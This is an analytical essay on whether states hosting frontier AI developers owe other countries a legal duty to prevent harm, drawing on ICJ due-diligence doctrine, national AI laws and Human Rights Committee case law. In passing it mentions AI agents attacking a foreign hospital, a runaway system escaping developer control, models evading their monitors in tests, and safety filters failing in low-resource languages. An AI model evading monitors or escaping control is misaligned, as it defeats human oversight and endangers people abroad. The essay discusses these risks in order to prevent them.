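| Capacity to prevent | Strong | Strong | Strong before release, very weak afterwards | Strong beforehand, perhaps none afterwards |
| Causal link | Arguable, because a criminal intervenes | Strong | Weak, because others modify and use the model | Strong if the system itself does the harm |
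| Verdict | Duty probably arises | Duty arises | Duty arises before the release of a model with dangerous new abilities | Duty probably arises for the most capable systems |

The hospital attack is the clearest case because the machines doing the damage are in the host state during the attack. Whether the agents malfunctioned or a customer directed them matters little, provided the state can have them switched off. If an American company's agents were running in Ireland, both countries could have a duty. Ireland could have the servers disconnected, and the United States could have required the company to test the agents first.

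The pathogen scenario is nearly as strong a case for the duty. A host state could defend itself by showing that the model gave the user nothing beyond what a library would have provided. That defence is harder to make when the developer has said it cannot rule out that the model would help significantly.

Whether releasing open weights triggers the duty will depend on the model, and most releases probably would not. A government's own policy can also count against it. The American AI Action Plan encourages companies to publish open models, so the United States could not easily claim that it did not know about a release. Encouraging open models is not in itself a breach, since they greatly benefit researchers and countries without their own developers. But a government that promotes their release has good reason to find out which ones are dangerous.

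The conclusion about the runaway system is the least certain, even though such a system could harm people without a criminal misusing it. It depends on whether a properly informed observer would take the danger seriously, and informed people disagree. The host state's own population would also be in danger, which gives its government a self-interested reason to act, but the government would still have a duty to everyone else.

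### The comparison with ordinary software

The best argument against all four verdicts starts from how states have treated software. American companies have exported operating systems, web browsers and programming tools for decades, and criminals have used them in many attacks. Sayapin recalls NotPetya, malware first aimed at Ukraine in 2017, which did billions of dollars of damage around the world. It spread partly through a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. As far as anyone has reported, no government claimed that the United States had broken the no-harm rule by hosting Microsoft.

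A defender of the host states would say this silence reflects a sensible limit. The maker of a general-purpose tool does not choose what people do with it, so the tool is too remote from any particular harm. Chemistry textbooks, for example, help poisoners as well as chemists. If every useful product made its home state responsible for preventing misuse abroad, governments would have to supervise almost everything their citizens sold or published.

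A partial reply is that only the open weights really resemble an export. In the other scenarios the model is still running on the developer's computers, or at least began there, and the company can often see what it is doing and intervene. A company that serves a model over the internet can end the conversation when a user starts asking about nerve agents, whereas a publisher cannot take a textbook back from a reader who does the same.

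Governments' silence is also weaker evidence than it first appears. A state may decline to bring a claim because it values its alliance with the United States or cannot prove what happened. Governments have also treated some software as dangerous. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that includes the United States, Britain and France, agreed to control exports of some software for breaking into computers. They did so for security reasons and didn't say that the no-harm rule required it, so the agreement doesn't prove a legal duty. But it shows that they could separate a small class of dangerous software from the rest.

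Some campaigners would class frontier AI as a whole as dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarises a model bill for a national liability law, compares the risk to those the law already treats as "abnormally dangerous", and gives help with a bioweapon as an example. The no-harm rule does not need such a broad category, since the International Law Commission tied danger to how and where people carry out an activity. So a model that drafts letters and writes ordinary code would be treated like other software, even if a burglar used it to plan a route. Hosting a developer would trigger the duty only if its models can add substantially to the risk of mass death or the loss of vital services, and the host state knows this or would have known if it had checked.

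## What would due diligence require of a host state, and do current laws provide it?

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion, which appears in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), gives the fullest judicial account of due diligence. The Court was writing about the environment, so its account applies to frontier AI only if the duty of prevention also covers AI. Otherwise, a host state would have only the narrower *Corfu Channel* duty.

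### How strict is the standard?

The basic test, from the Court's 2007 genocide judgment, is whether a state used all the means reasonably available to it. The more probable and serious the harm, the more the state must do. A government would therefore need to take far more care over a model that can help design a virus than over one that can help write convincing spam.

For climate change, the Court went further. It set a "stringent" general standard for all states and required heightened vigilance. Its reasons were specific to the climate: the UN's climate panel had established the cause of the danger beyond dispute, every state contributes to the danger and suffers from it, and the danger is urgent.

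Scientific agreement is the hardest of these to match. There is good evidence that AI models can find and exploit software flaws, but scientists don't agree on the chance of losing control of an AI system. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it lacks the climate panel's record of more than thirty years. A lawyer therefore can't simply apply the "stringent" standard to AI as a whole. Dangers with strong evidence behind them, such as cyberattacks, don't need that standard, because the ordinary rule ties the care required to the probability and severity of harm and so already calls for a high level.

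The Court then listed seven elements of due diligence: appropriate measures, scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, the state's capabilities, precaution, risk assessment, and notification and consultation. It drew most of them from earlier cases about rivers and the seabed, so they depend much less on the facts of climate change. It also said that whether a state has met them is an objective question, so a government's sincere belief that it did enough is no defence.

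### Binding rules and enforcement

Due diligence first requires a state to take appropriate measures. The state must have a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make that system work. On climate change, the Court said that the rules must cover private as well as public operators, with effective monitoring.

For frontier AI, due diligence would require a law that makes developers test their most capable models before release, protect those models from theft and report serious incidents. A regulator would need the power to inspect developers, fine them and block a release. Developers' promises would not be enough on their own, because a company can drop a promise when a competitor gets ahead.

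The law could also cover the companies that supply computing power. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes adjusting their duties to the severity and likelihood of the harm, what they know, and how much control they have over the customer. A cloud company might have to report certain high-risk activity and suspend a particular customer. The paper proposes these duties because liability laws usually take effect only after the damage is done.

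The US Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier developers, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

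Secret supervision may well prevent harm, and the Court did not say that every measure must be public. If the NSA stopped the release of a model that could have shut down hospitals in Manila, the United States would have used a means at its disposal. But the arrangement lacks enforcement if companies can ignore the government's requests. When the administration asked developers to pause some research on encryption in 2026, it was unclear whether all of them did, according to VandeHei. Other governments also have no way to tell whether the NSA considers the danger to their people or only the danger to Americans.

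### Finding out what the models can do

States must seek out the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm would be. The Court made an exception for states that lack the capacity to obtain this information or act on it. A small country that only hosts a data centre might qualify, but the United States, China and the United Kingdom could not.

The natural counterpart for AI is a public body with the staff, computers and legal access to test models before release. Britain has the AI Security Institute and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities. Such a body needs access as much as skill, because if it can test a model only when the developer agrees, it will learn least about the developers with the most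 to hide.

The Court also expects states to use readily available technology where it can deal with a risk, although cost may be a crucial factor. One example in AI is filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Several developers already run them, so a host state would find it hard to explain why it let another developer of equally capable models operate without them.

How much diligence is required depends partly on the state's capabilities. The Court said that the standard rises as a state develops, and that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. China could not rely on its status as a developing country if its companies were building some of the world's most capable models, because the Court looks at a state's actual circumstances and not only at whether it is classed as developed or developing.

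### Standards and precaution

Non-binding international standards can help define due diligence. In the climate case, the standards included some decisions by the parties to the climate treaties and recommended technical practices. Britain and the United States may be right that the UN's voluntary cyber norm creates no obligation, but if they owe a duty of prevention for some other reason, a court could use voluntary standards to judge how well they performed it. The Paris Call's promise of outside testing could serve the same purpose, at least for the countries that signed it.

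The Court said that full compliance in good faith with the climate treaties suggests that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties too. A state outside those treaties that does not co-operate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies are good enough. No treaty on AI serves this purpose, so neither a host state nor its critics have a similar checklist for assessing its conduct.

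Precaution governs what a state must do before the evidence is complete. The Court agreed with the 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining that a state may not ignore plausible signs of danger. It also cited the 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, which is limited to "cost-effective measures".

Nobody can say how likely a runaway system is to cause a worldwide disaster, but tests in which models evade their monitors and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are plausible signs of this risk. They would justify measures such as outside testing, limits on what agents can reach during training, and a rehearsed shutdown procedure, but not, by themselves, a ban on training. Precaution requires a state to act on weaker evidence, but how much it must do still depends on how strong the evidence is.

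### Assessing harm in other countries

The Court described the environmental impact assessment for industrial projects as one application of a general rule that states must assess risks to the environment. It still let each state decide what an assessment must contain, but it added two ideas that apply fairly well to AI.

The Court accepted that states may assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities. A government could likewise study what models of a certain size can generally do instead of requiring a separate inquiry into every small update. The Court also said that particularly significant projects need their own assessment, which may have to include "downstream effects". For an oil field, these would include the effects of burning the oil, and for a model, what customers do with it and, if the developer publishes the weights, what people do after removing its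 safeguards.

Assessing effects abroad would also require different tests, because developers who test only for harm at home would miss some risks. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply when the user writes in a language with less training data. A hospital in Manila may run older software than one in Chicago, so an attack that fails in American tests could succeed there. A country with few laboratories might take weeks longer to identify a new virus.

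The duty to follow these procedures is separate from the substantive duty to prevent harm. If the United States let a company release a model without assessing the danger to other countries, it could be in breach even if the model turned out to be harmless, as Costa Rica was for building its road without an assessment.

### What counting foreign deaths does to a budget

Suppose that a kind of frontier model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills ten million people, distributed across countries in proportion to population. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If the host state has 4 per cent of the world's population, roughly the American share, 40 of those deaths would occur there and 960 abroad.

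Suppose this state is willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent one death and is considering three precautions. Their costs and effects are invented, and each precaution is compared with doing nothing.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Cut in the risk | Deaths avoided at home | Deaths avoided worldwide | Value, home only | Value, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | $100 million | 30% | 12 | 300 | $120 million | $3 billion |
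| Strong protection against theft of models | $1 billion | 40% | 16 | 400 | $160 million | $4 billion |
| A six-month delay to every release | $8 billion | 20% | 8 | 200 | $80 million | $2 billion |

Counting foreign deaths changes a government's decision only on protection against theft. A government that cared only about its own people would reject that protection, even though it is worth four times its cost when foreign deaths are counted. The same government would still require outside testing, because the benefit to its own people justifies the cost. The delay is not worth its cost even when foreign deaths are included.

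The answer can change even if deaths abroad count for less than deaths at home. Protection against theft costs as much as the state would pay to prevent 100 deaths at home. It prevents 16 deaths at home and 384 abroad, so it becomes worthwhile once a death abroad counts for (100 − 16) ÷ 384, or about 22 per cent, of a death at home.

The distortion would be worse in the United Kingdom, which has a much smaller share of the world's people, and milder in China.

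The Court made cost relevant, though it did not endorse this kind of calculation or set a weight for foreign lives. A state that argues that a precaution costs too much has to compare that cost with something. It cannot sensibly leave harm in other states out of the comparison, because the purpose of the duty is to prevent that harm.

A host state could fairly reply that foreigners also benefit from AI. If a six-month delay held back a new malaria drug, most of the people who died waiting for it would be abroad. Anyone who counts the foreign victims of an accident must count these deaths too, which would strengthen the case against delay. This objection has little force against requiring protection from theft, because customers can still use a model that thieves cannot copy.

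### Who heard about the encryption weaknesses?

Notification is the last of the Court's seven elements, and an episode in late 2026 shows how difficult it can be. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when.

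VandeHei reports that the private conversations began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies have not published the dates of their discoveries, so they may have made this progress before they found the weaknesses they confirmed in December.

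The public heard on 2 December, when the NSA and two other American bodies issued a joint statement that named no company and no discovery (Robinson 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards.

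Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. In response to the American advice, the NCSC publicly urged organisations to keep to its existing timetable.

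It is less clear who else knew. Germany's cyber security office, the BSI, called for stronger encryption after the NSA had done so, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published guidance in *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026). Either country may have been briefed without saying so. Nobody has published a list of the governments that were briefed, and there is no public sign that countries outside the American alliances heard anything before 2 December.

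The 2001 draft articles probably do not apply, because reading someone's messages is not a physical consequence. But they are the most detailed text on notification, so asking whether this would have satisfied them helps show what a similar duty for AI would require.

The companies created a danger even though the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. A company that knows how to exploit a weakness has something worth stealing, and so does a company whose model can find more. American intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the work, which is a recognised risk to every country that relies on the same encryption.

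Under Article 8, every state likely to be affected would be entitled to notice. Banks and ministries almost everywhere use common encryption standards, so nearly every state would qualify, whether or not it is an American ally. The article's six-month period is for other states to reply, so the United States could not use it to justify waiting from summer to December to notify them. It could, however, reasonably take some time to check that the companies were right.

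The Court's version of the duty leads to much the same result, because prevention here depends on notice. A country that builds a dangerous road can make the slopes safe by itself, but the United States cannot replace the encryption in a Kenyan ministry. Kenya has to do that, and it can't prioritize the work unless it knows of a reason to.

Delay could also do damage even if there were no immediate threat. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that attackers can collect encrypted information now and decrypt it later, and that replacing encryption takes years. If Kenya learned of the problem four months late, an attacker could store four more months of Kenya's messages.

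The American government has a strong answer, which is that warning every state would also inform every attacker. When Uruguay tells Argentina about a pulp mill, Argentina cannot use the information to pollute someone else's river. But a government that learned which algorithm was weak could look for the weakness itself and use it against other countries, so wider notice might have increased the harm it was meant to prevent.

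Article 14 was written for secrets of this kind. It would let the United States withhold the methods, and probably the names of the algorithms, but not stay completely silent about the danger. The statement of 2 December described the danger in general terms and reached all governments at once, so its content seems defensible. The timing is harder to defend, because the United States could have told all governments in the autumn to speed up their migration without revealing anything it did not reveal in December.

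Giving Britain more detail could also be compatible with article 14, since a state may trust some governments to keep a secret and not others. But that difference in trust would not explain giving all other governments nothing in the meantime.

Article 17 requires immediate warning of an emergency. Whitehouse and the companies said that there was no immediate threat. The American agencies said only that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which leaves open the possibility of an immediate threat to a few targets. On the public evidence, there was no emergency, so article 17 did not apply.

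That would change if someone stole the methods and began to use them. The United States would then owe every state at risk an immediate warning, and it probably could not rely on the secrecy exception to withhold details. Preparing the message in advance would help. Governments can issue joint warnings, as the Five Eyes governments did about AI and hacking in June 2026, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026).

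### Whose harm do current laws count?

AI laws differ in whether they cover people abroad. Some do not specify where victims must be, some protect only the home population or market, and some host states have no binding law on frontier developers.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert help with a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control. The law does not specify where the harm must occur, so an incident of this kind that killed sixty people in Manila would meet the definition.

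SB 53 regulates what a company does when it develops and releases a model. If that happens in California, applying the law to it is domestic, wherever the people at risk live. A developer might still object that American courts presume a statute concerns domestic matters unless the legislature clearly indicates otherwise, but that presumption is a poor fit for a law that regulates conduct in California. However, SB 53 doesn't say whether deaths abroad count, and officials who want to ignore them could use that omission. Adding the phrase "in any country" would prevent this.

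SB 53 is weaker on the other elements. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. But they do not need approval to release a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies that spend billions on training. It is also unclear whether the duty to report incidents would have covered the encryption weaknesses, since the companies had discovered what their models could do but nothing had gone wrong.

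**New York's RAISE Act** is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also does not require victims to be in any particular place. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not count towards American compliance in December 2026.

**The EU AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". This includes risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but the risk must have a significant impact on the Union's market, and the duty to assess covers risks at the level of the Union. A pandemic would qualify because it would reach Europe, but an attack on hospitals in one African country might not.

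The EU's AI Act also leaves a gap for models that nobody offers in Europe. If a French company trained a model and sold it only to customers in Africa, the Act's duties for general-purpose models would probably not apply, because they depend on placing the model on the Union's market. France would then need some other law to supervise a danger in its own territory. The Act does have stronger enforcement than California's law, though. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, order restrictions and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

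China's main binding rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that offers a model only abroad. They require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, and many of their provisions concern what users may read. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 add a general commitment to monitor AI risks. The government's safety framework discusses weapons and loss of control in more detail but is not binding.

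The **United Kingdom** has no binding law on the safety of frontier models. It does well on scientific information, because its AI Security Institute may be among the best in the world at assessing what models can do. But the UK falls short on appropriate measures, because it cannot order a developer to act on the institute's findings.

Britain most clearly fails the Court's standard, which calls for legislation and enforcement, because it has neither for this purpose. China's rules fail it for models offered only abroad, although Chinese officials have many informal ways to stop a company. The EU's law would fail in fewer cases, because most disasters large enough to matter would also affect Europe.

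The United States is the hardest to judge. California's law has the broadest definition of harm in force, and under international law it counts as part of the American effort to prevent harm. But the law covers some American developers' activities less certainly than others, its penalties are small, and the federal supervision that might make up for these weaknesses is secret. A court would probably find that the United States had some of the required elements but no reliable system to stop a release that mainly endangered people abroad.

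None of these laws requires officials to warn a foreign government about a dangerous model. A state can do that without a statute, as the United States did when it briefed Britain. But without a rule or a settled practice, a government is likely to warn its allies first, and a country without such an ally may learn of the danger only from the news.

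## What has the Human Rights Committee said about protecting lives abroad?

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives rights to individuals, whereas under the no-harm rule people abroad depend on their own governments to bring a claim. Article 6 of the Covenant, which does not mention where people live, declares that every human being has the inherent right to life. It also requires the law to protect that right and forbids anyone to take a life arbitrarily.

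Article 2(1) limits to whom a state owes duties under the treaty. Each state undertakes to "respect and to ensure" the Covenant's rights to all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Ensuring the right to life includes protecting people from companies such as AI developers, so the question is whether a state must also protect people in other countries from them.

### Two readings of "and"

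On the first reading of article 2(1), the Covenant protects only people who are both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. A woman in Manila would then have no rights against the United States, even if American agents kidnapped her there. On the second reading, the Covenant protects people in the state's territory and also people elsewhere who are subject to its jurisdiction. The woman could then have rights against the United States, depending on what "jurisdiction" means.

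Ordinary grammar and some of the drafting history support the first reading. In 1950 the United States asked for the reference to territory because it did not want to be obliged to legislate for people in the countries it was occupying after the Second World War. But this reading fits badly with other parts of the treaty. Article 12, for example, protects people's right to enter their own country, which is mainly useful to people outside it.

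The Human Rights Committee has long used the second reading, but one of its members, David Moore, wrote in 2020 that there were strong arguments for the first. *Extraterritoriality* (2025), a chapter in a book on climate litigation edited by Wewerinke-Singh and Mead, describes the territorial approach as the dominant interpretation of human rights law generally. One reason it gives is that protecting another country's citizens may seem to interfere with that country's sovereignty. This objection is weaker when applied to regulating AI developers, because a host state can do that within its own territory.

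### From a kidnapping to a causal chain

The Committee first rejected a strict territorial limit in a case about a kidnapping. In July 1976, Uruguayan agents in Buenos Aires seized Sergio López Burgos, a Uruguayan trade unionist who had become a refugee in Argentina. They held him there in secret for about two weeks and then took him to Uruguay, where he suffered further detention and torture. In *López Burgos v. Uruguay* (1981), the Committee held Uruguay responsible for what its agents had done in both countries.

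The UN Human Rights Committee reasoned that jurisdiction refers "not to the place where the violation occurred" but to the relationship between the individual and the state. The Committee considered it unconscionable to let a state commit abuses abroad that the Covenant forbids at home.

Christian Tomuschat, a German member of the Committee, added an explanation of why article 2(1) mentions territory. He said the drafters recognized that a state usually cannot guarantee people's rights in a country where it has no police or courts, but did not mean to let states attack people abroad. His explanation leaves room for a duty over AI developers, because the practical difficulty is much smaller when the source of the danger is in the state's own territory.

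In 2004 the Committee generalized its approach in General Comment No. 31, saying that a state owes the Covenant's rights to anyone within its "power or effective control", even outside its territory. It gave the example of soldiers on a peacekeeping mission. The state still needed some control over the person, as Uruguay had over López Burgos.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views of the Human Rights Committee under article 5, paragraph 4* (2009) concern a man who came to harm after leaving the Romanian embassy in Baghdad. Mohammad Munaf, an Iraqi and American national, went to Iraq in 2005 as a guide for three Romanian journalists. Kidnappers held the group for almost two months. After their release they went to the embassy, and Munaf left it with American officials. An Iraqi court later sentenced him to death over the kidnapping, but a higher court overturned the conviction.

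Munaf argued that Romania had exposed him to this by letting him go. The Committee accepted that a state can be responsible for a violation in another country if it is "a link in the causal chain" that makes the violation possible. The risk must be a necessary and foreseeable consequence, judged on what the state knew at the time. Munaf lost because Romania could not have known when he left the embassy that he would face a criminal trial.

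### Canadian companies in the West Bank

In both of these cases the person had at some point been under the control of the state's officials. *Decision adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017) concerns *Yassin v. Canada*, the UN Human Rights Committee's first individual complaint about what a state's companies had done abroad. Residents of Bil'in, a Palestinian village in the West Bank, complained about two Quebec companies, Green Park International and Green Mount International. The companies were helping to build an Israeli settlement on about a quarter of the village's historical land, which the residents had used for olive groves and grazing.

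The residents first sued the companies in Quebec. The court declined to hear the case because it thought Israeli courts were better placed to decide it, and two appeals failed. The residents then complained to the Committee that Canada had failed to regulate the companies properly or to provide a remedy for those affected. Their complaint concerned their homes, culture and freedom of movement, among other things, but did not invoke the right to life.

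Canada replied that it had no jurisdiction of any kind over people in Bil'in. The companies' president said they had registered in Canada only for Israeli tax reasons, and they had no assets there. Canada also quoted the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states are "not generally required" to regulate what their companies do abroad.

The Committee found the complaint inadmissible but did not accept Canada's whole argument. The companies themselves were within Canada's territory and jurisdiction, and the Committee considered that in some situations a state must ensure that such companies do not impair people's rights abroad. This was especially so for violations as serious as the ones alleged. But the residents had not supplied enough information about three matters:

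- Canada's existing rules for the companies and its capacity to regulate what they were doing;
- the companies' role in the building work and its effect on the residents' rights;
- what Canada could reasonably have known, including whether it could foresee the consequences.

In a concurring opinion, two members, Olivier de Frouville and Yadh Ben Achour, pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Article 2(1) concerns whether the victims are within a state's jurisdiction, and a company may be within Canada's jurisdiction when its victims are not. They tried to fill the gap by arguing that a state with enough influence over a company indirectly exercises power over the people the company affects. They proposed two conditions for jurisdiction: the state can effectively regulate the company's activities, and it actually knows of those activities and their necessary and foreseeable consequences.

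Frontier developers have much closer ties to their host states than Green Park and Green Mount had to Canada. Those two companies had little more than a registration in Quebec, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and many of their researchers in California. A complainant could therefore more easily show that the host state was able to regulate the company. The condition of actual knowledge would suit frontier AI less well, because it would reward a government for not testing models.

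### Control over what?

The Committee adopted General Comment No. 36, on the right to life, the year after *Yassin*. Paragraph 22 turns the principle from that case into a requirement. If an activity wholly or partly in a state's territory has a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad, the state must take legislative and other measures to ensure that the activity is consistent with article 6. The paragraph expressly includes the activities of companies based in the state's territory.

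Paragraph 63 explains how those people come within the state's jurisdiction. Under the 2004 comment, jurisdiction depended on whether the state had power or effective control over a person. The Committee's new test covers everyone "over whose enjoyment of the right to life" the state has power or effective control, including people abroad whom its military or other activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) describes this change as arguably expanding the usual concept of jurisdiction.

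The difference matters for AI. Suppose a patient in Manila depends on a ventilator, and AI agents in a Californian data centre can shut off the hospital's power. No American official has any control over the patient, so under the older test she would be outside American jurisdiction. But the American government can have the agents switched off, which gives it some control over whether she lives. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Operationalising General Comment No 36 and the Impact Model of Jurisdiction* (2021) calls the new approach the "impact model".

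The Committee cited fairly thin authority for this approach. For the sentence in paragraph 63 about activities affecting people abroad, it cited a passage on drone strikes from its 2014 review of the United States. A drone strike is a state's own attack, so that passage supports a duty to refrain from killing better than a duty to regulate companies. For the part of paragraph 22 about companies, it cited *Yassin*, where the complaint had failed, and its reviews of Canada, Germany and South Korea.

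In the German review, the Committee only "encouraged" the government to make clear that it expected companies to respect human rights throughout their operations. Canada argued in *Yassin* that such comments invited states to regulate companies abroad but did not oblige them to. The Committee nevertheless used mandatory language in 2018, when it wrote "must".

The general comment also connects the right to life with the duty of prevention. In paragraph 62, the Human Rights Committee says that states' obligations under international environmental law should inform the content of article 6, and it mentions impact assessments, consultation with other states and notice of emergencies. The Committee gave no similar list for technology. The passage closest to AI is about autonomous weapons. The Committee thinks nobody should develop these weapons and put them into operation without first establishing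 that their use conforms with article 6.

### A shipwreck between Italy and Malta

Dimitrova (2022) explains in *Rethinking ‘Jurisdiction’ in International Human Rights Law in Rescue Operations at Sea* that the Committee first applied the new test to people in distress at sea in a case about the drowning of more than 200 people in the Mediterranean in October 2013. The facts are in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021), on a complaint against Italy.

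A fishing vessel carrying over 400 people, most of them Syrian refugees, left Libya in the night. A few hours later, another boat fired on it and it began to take on water. Someone on board telephoned the Italian rescue centre, at about 11 a.m. according to the complainants and at 12.26 p.m. according to Italy. The vessel was in Malta's search and rescue area, so the Italians passed the case to Malta, which confirmed in writing at 2.35 p.m. that it would coordinate the rescue.

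An Italian navy ship, the *Libra*, was only about an hour away from the vessel in distress. Malta asked for it more than once, but Italy did not send it until after 5 p.m., when the vessel in distress had already capsized. The complainants also relied on recorded phone calls in which the navy reportedly ordered the *Libra* to move away so that Malta would not leave the rescue to Italy. Italy did not clearly explain or refute this.

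The Committee found that a "special relationship of dependency" had arisen between Italy and the people on board. It based this partly on the first telephone calls, the nearness of the *Libra* and the rescue centre's continued involvement, and partly on Italy's duties under the law of the sea to respond to distress calls and cooperate in rescues. Italy's decisions therefore affected the passengers directly and in a reasonably foreseeable way, which put the passengers within its jurisdiction. The Committee also found that Italy had violated their right to life, both by failing to show due diligence and by failing to investigate promptly.

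By contrast, the UN Human Rights Committee's *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2021), which dates from March 2020, found the complaint against Malta inadmissible because the complainants had not first tried the Maltese courts. The Committee considered that the passengers were also within Malta's jurisdiction, but it did not rule on whether Malta, which had the main responsibility for the rescue, had violated the right to life.

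Five of the fifteen members who took part in the Italian case dissented, including Yuval Shany, who had led much of the drafting of General Comment No. 36. Shany, Christof Heyns and Photini Pazartzis accepted that Italy may have made critical mistakes, but thought the majority had confused the ability to bring people under a state's control with actually doing so. In their view, the passengers came under Italian control only when the *Libra* took over coordination at the scene at 6.30 p.m.

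Andreas Zimmermann, who also dissented, worried that governments might order their ships to keep away from sinking boats if being near one could create legal duties. Moore feared that uncertainty about who was responsible would slow future rescues. Hélène Tigroudja agreed with the result but thought the majority had confused jurisdiction with what Italy owed the passengers. She would have relied on the causal chain from *Munaf*. Vella de Fremeaux and Attard (2021), in *Rescue at Sea and the Establishment of Jurisdiction*, also find the complainants' argument about a causal link more plausible.

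The dissenters' objection is weaker against a state that hosts an AI developer than it was against Italy. Italy would have had to send a ship to another country's rescue area to gain control of anything, whereas the United States already has legal power over a developer in California. But Shany and the two other members were asking about control over the victims. If they are right, control over a developer is not enough, and the patient in Manila remains outside American jurisdiction even if the government could easily have protected her.

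In the *Italy* case, the passengers had also spoken to Italian officials, and treaties on rescue at sea already required Italy to help them. People endangered by an AI model might have had no such contact with the host state, and no treaty gives it an equally specific duty towards them. A later decision could confine the "special relationship" to emergencies at sea, although paragraph 22 of the general comment requires no such relationship.

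### Is the effect of AI "direct"?

The Committee has not defined "direct", but the shipwreck case shows that the state need not be the only cause of death, or even the main one. Other people had shot at the vessel and Malta was in charge of the rescue, while Italy contributed by doing too little. However, after Italy failed to send its ship, the passengers died without anyone making a further decision to kill them.

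One could read "direct" strictly, to cover only deaths that the activity causes without another person's decision. This reading would include deaths caused by a runaway system or by a malfunctioning AI agent that shuts down a hospital, but not deaths caused by a terrorist who makes a virus with a model's help.

At the other extreme, "direct" could include any real contribution to a death. The word would then add almost nothing to "reasonably foreseeable", and the Committee presumably meant the two conditions to require different things. Most harm from open-weight models is therefore hard to count as direct, because other people download the models, modify them and run them on their own computers.

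The best reading probably lies between these two. A terrorist's choice need not break the link if the developer is still running the model and could refuse to help. Paragraph 21 of the general comment gives this reading some support. It requires states to protect people from criminals and terrorists and to reduce the spread of lethal weapons to people without authorisation, so the Committee clearly did not think a killer's free choice ends the state's responsibility. But the paragraph describes what a state must do for people already within its jurisdiction, so it does not prove that an equally indirect danger can bring someone in Manila within American jurisdiction.

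### Is it "reasonably foreseeable"?

Foreseeability is easier to establish for a host state, because developers and governments have warned since at least 2023 that frontier models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Romania, by contrast, had no reason to expect Munaf's trial.

The general comment requires states to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats. The duty also covers general dangers in society such as frequent industrial accidents, whose victims nobody can name in advance. A host state can therefore have this duty without being able to foresee who the victims will be, even though Italy knew about a particular boat.

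Probability is harder to assess. *Munaf* required the *risk* of a violation to be a necessary and foreseeable consequence. In the earlier pathogen example, access to a frontier model raised the chance of a deadly attack only slightly. The attack is plainly not a "necessary" consequence of offering the model, but a model that gives terrorists real help does increase the risk, even though an attack remains unlikely. The general comment left out the word "necessary", so a small but well-understood risk of mass death could well be foreseeable enough. Druzin and colleagues would go further and use precaution to cover threats whose probability is unknown.

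Whether the two conditions are met therefore depends on the danger. The attack on the hospital by agents in the host state meets both. Help with a pathogen is foreseeable, but it is arguable whether the effect is direct. Harm from open weights may be just as foreseeable but will often be too indirect. A runaway system would kill people directly, but experts disagree about whether anyone can reasonably foresee this.

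### How much legal weight do these statements have?

The Committee's general comments and its findings on individual complaints, called views, are not binding in the way a court's judgment is. Department of Justice Canada's *International Human Rights Complaints* takes this position on views and adds that Canada considers adverse views carefully and in good faith. But the Covenant itself is binding, so a government that rejects the Committee's interpretation still needs a better interpretation of its obligations.

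In 2010, the International Court of Justice said that it did not have to follow the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but should give it "great weight", because states had created the Committee specifically to supervise the treaty and because the Court wanted international law to be clear and consistent. The case concerned Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo (then Zaire) had detained and expelled. The Court interpreted the Covenant as the Committee had, and found that the expulsion had violated it.

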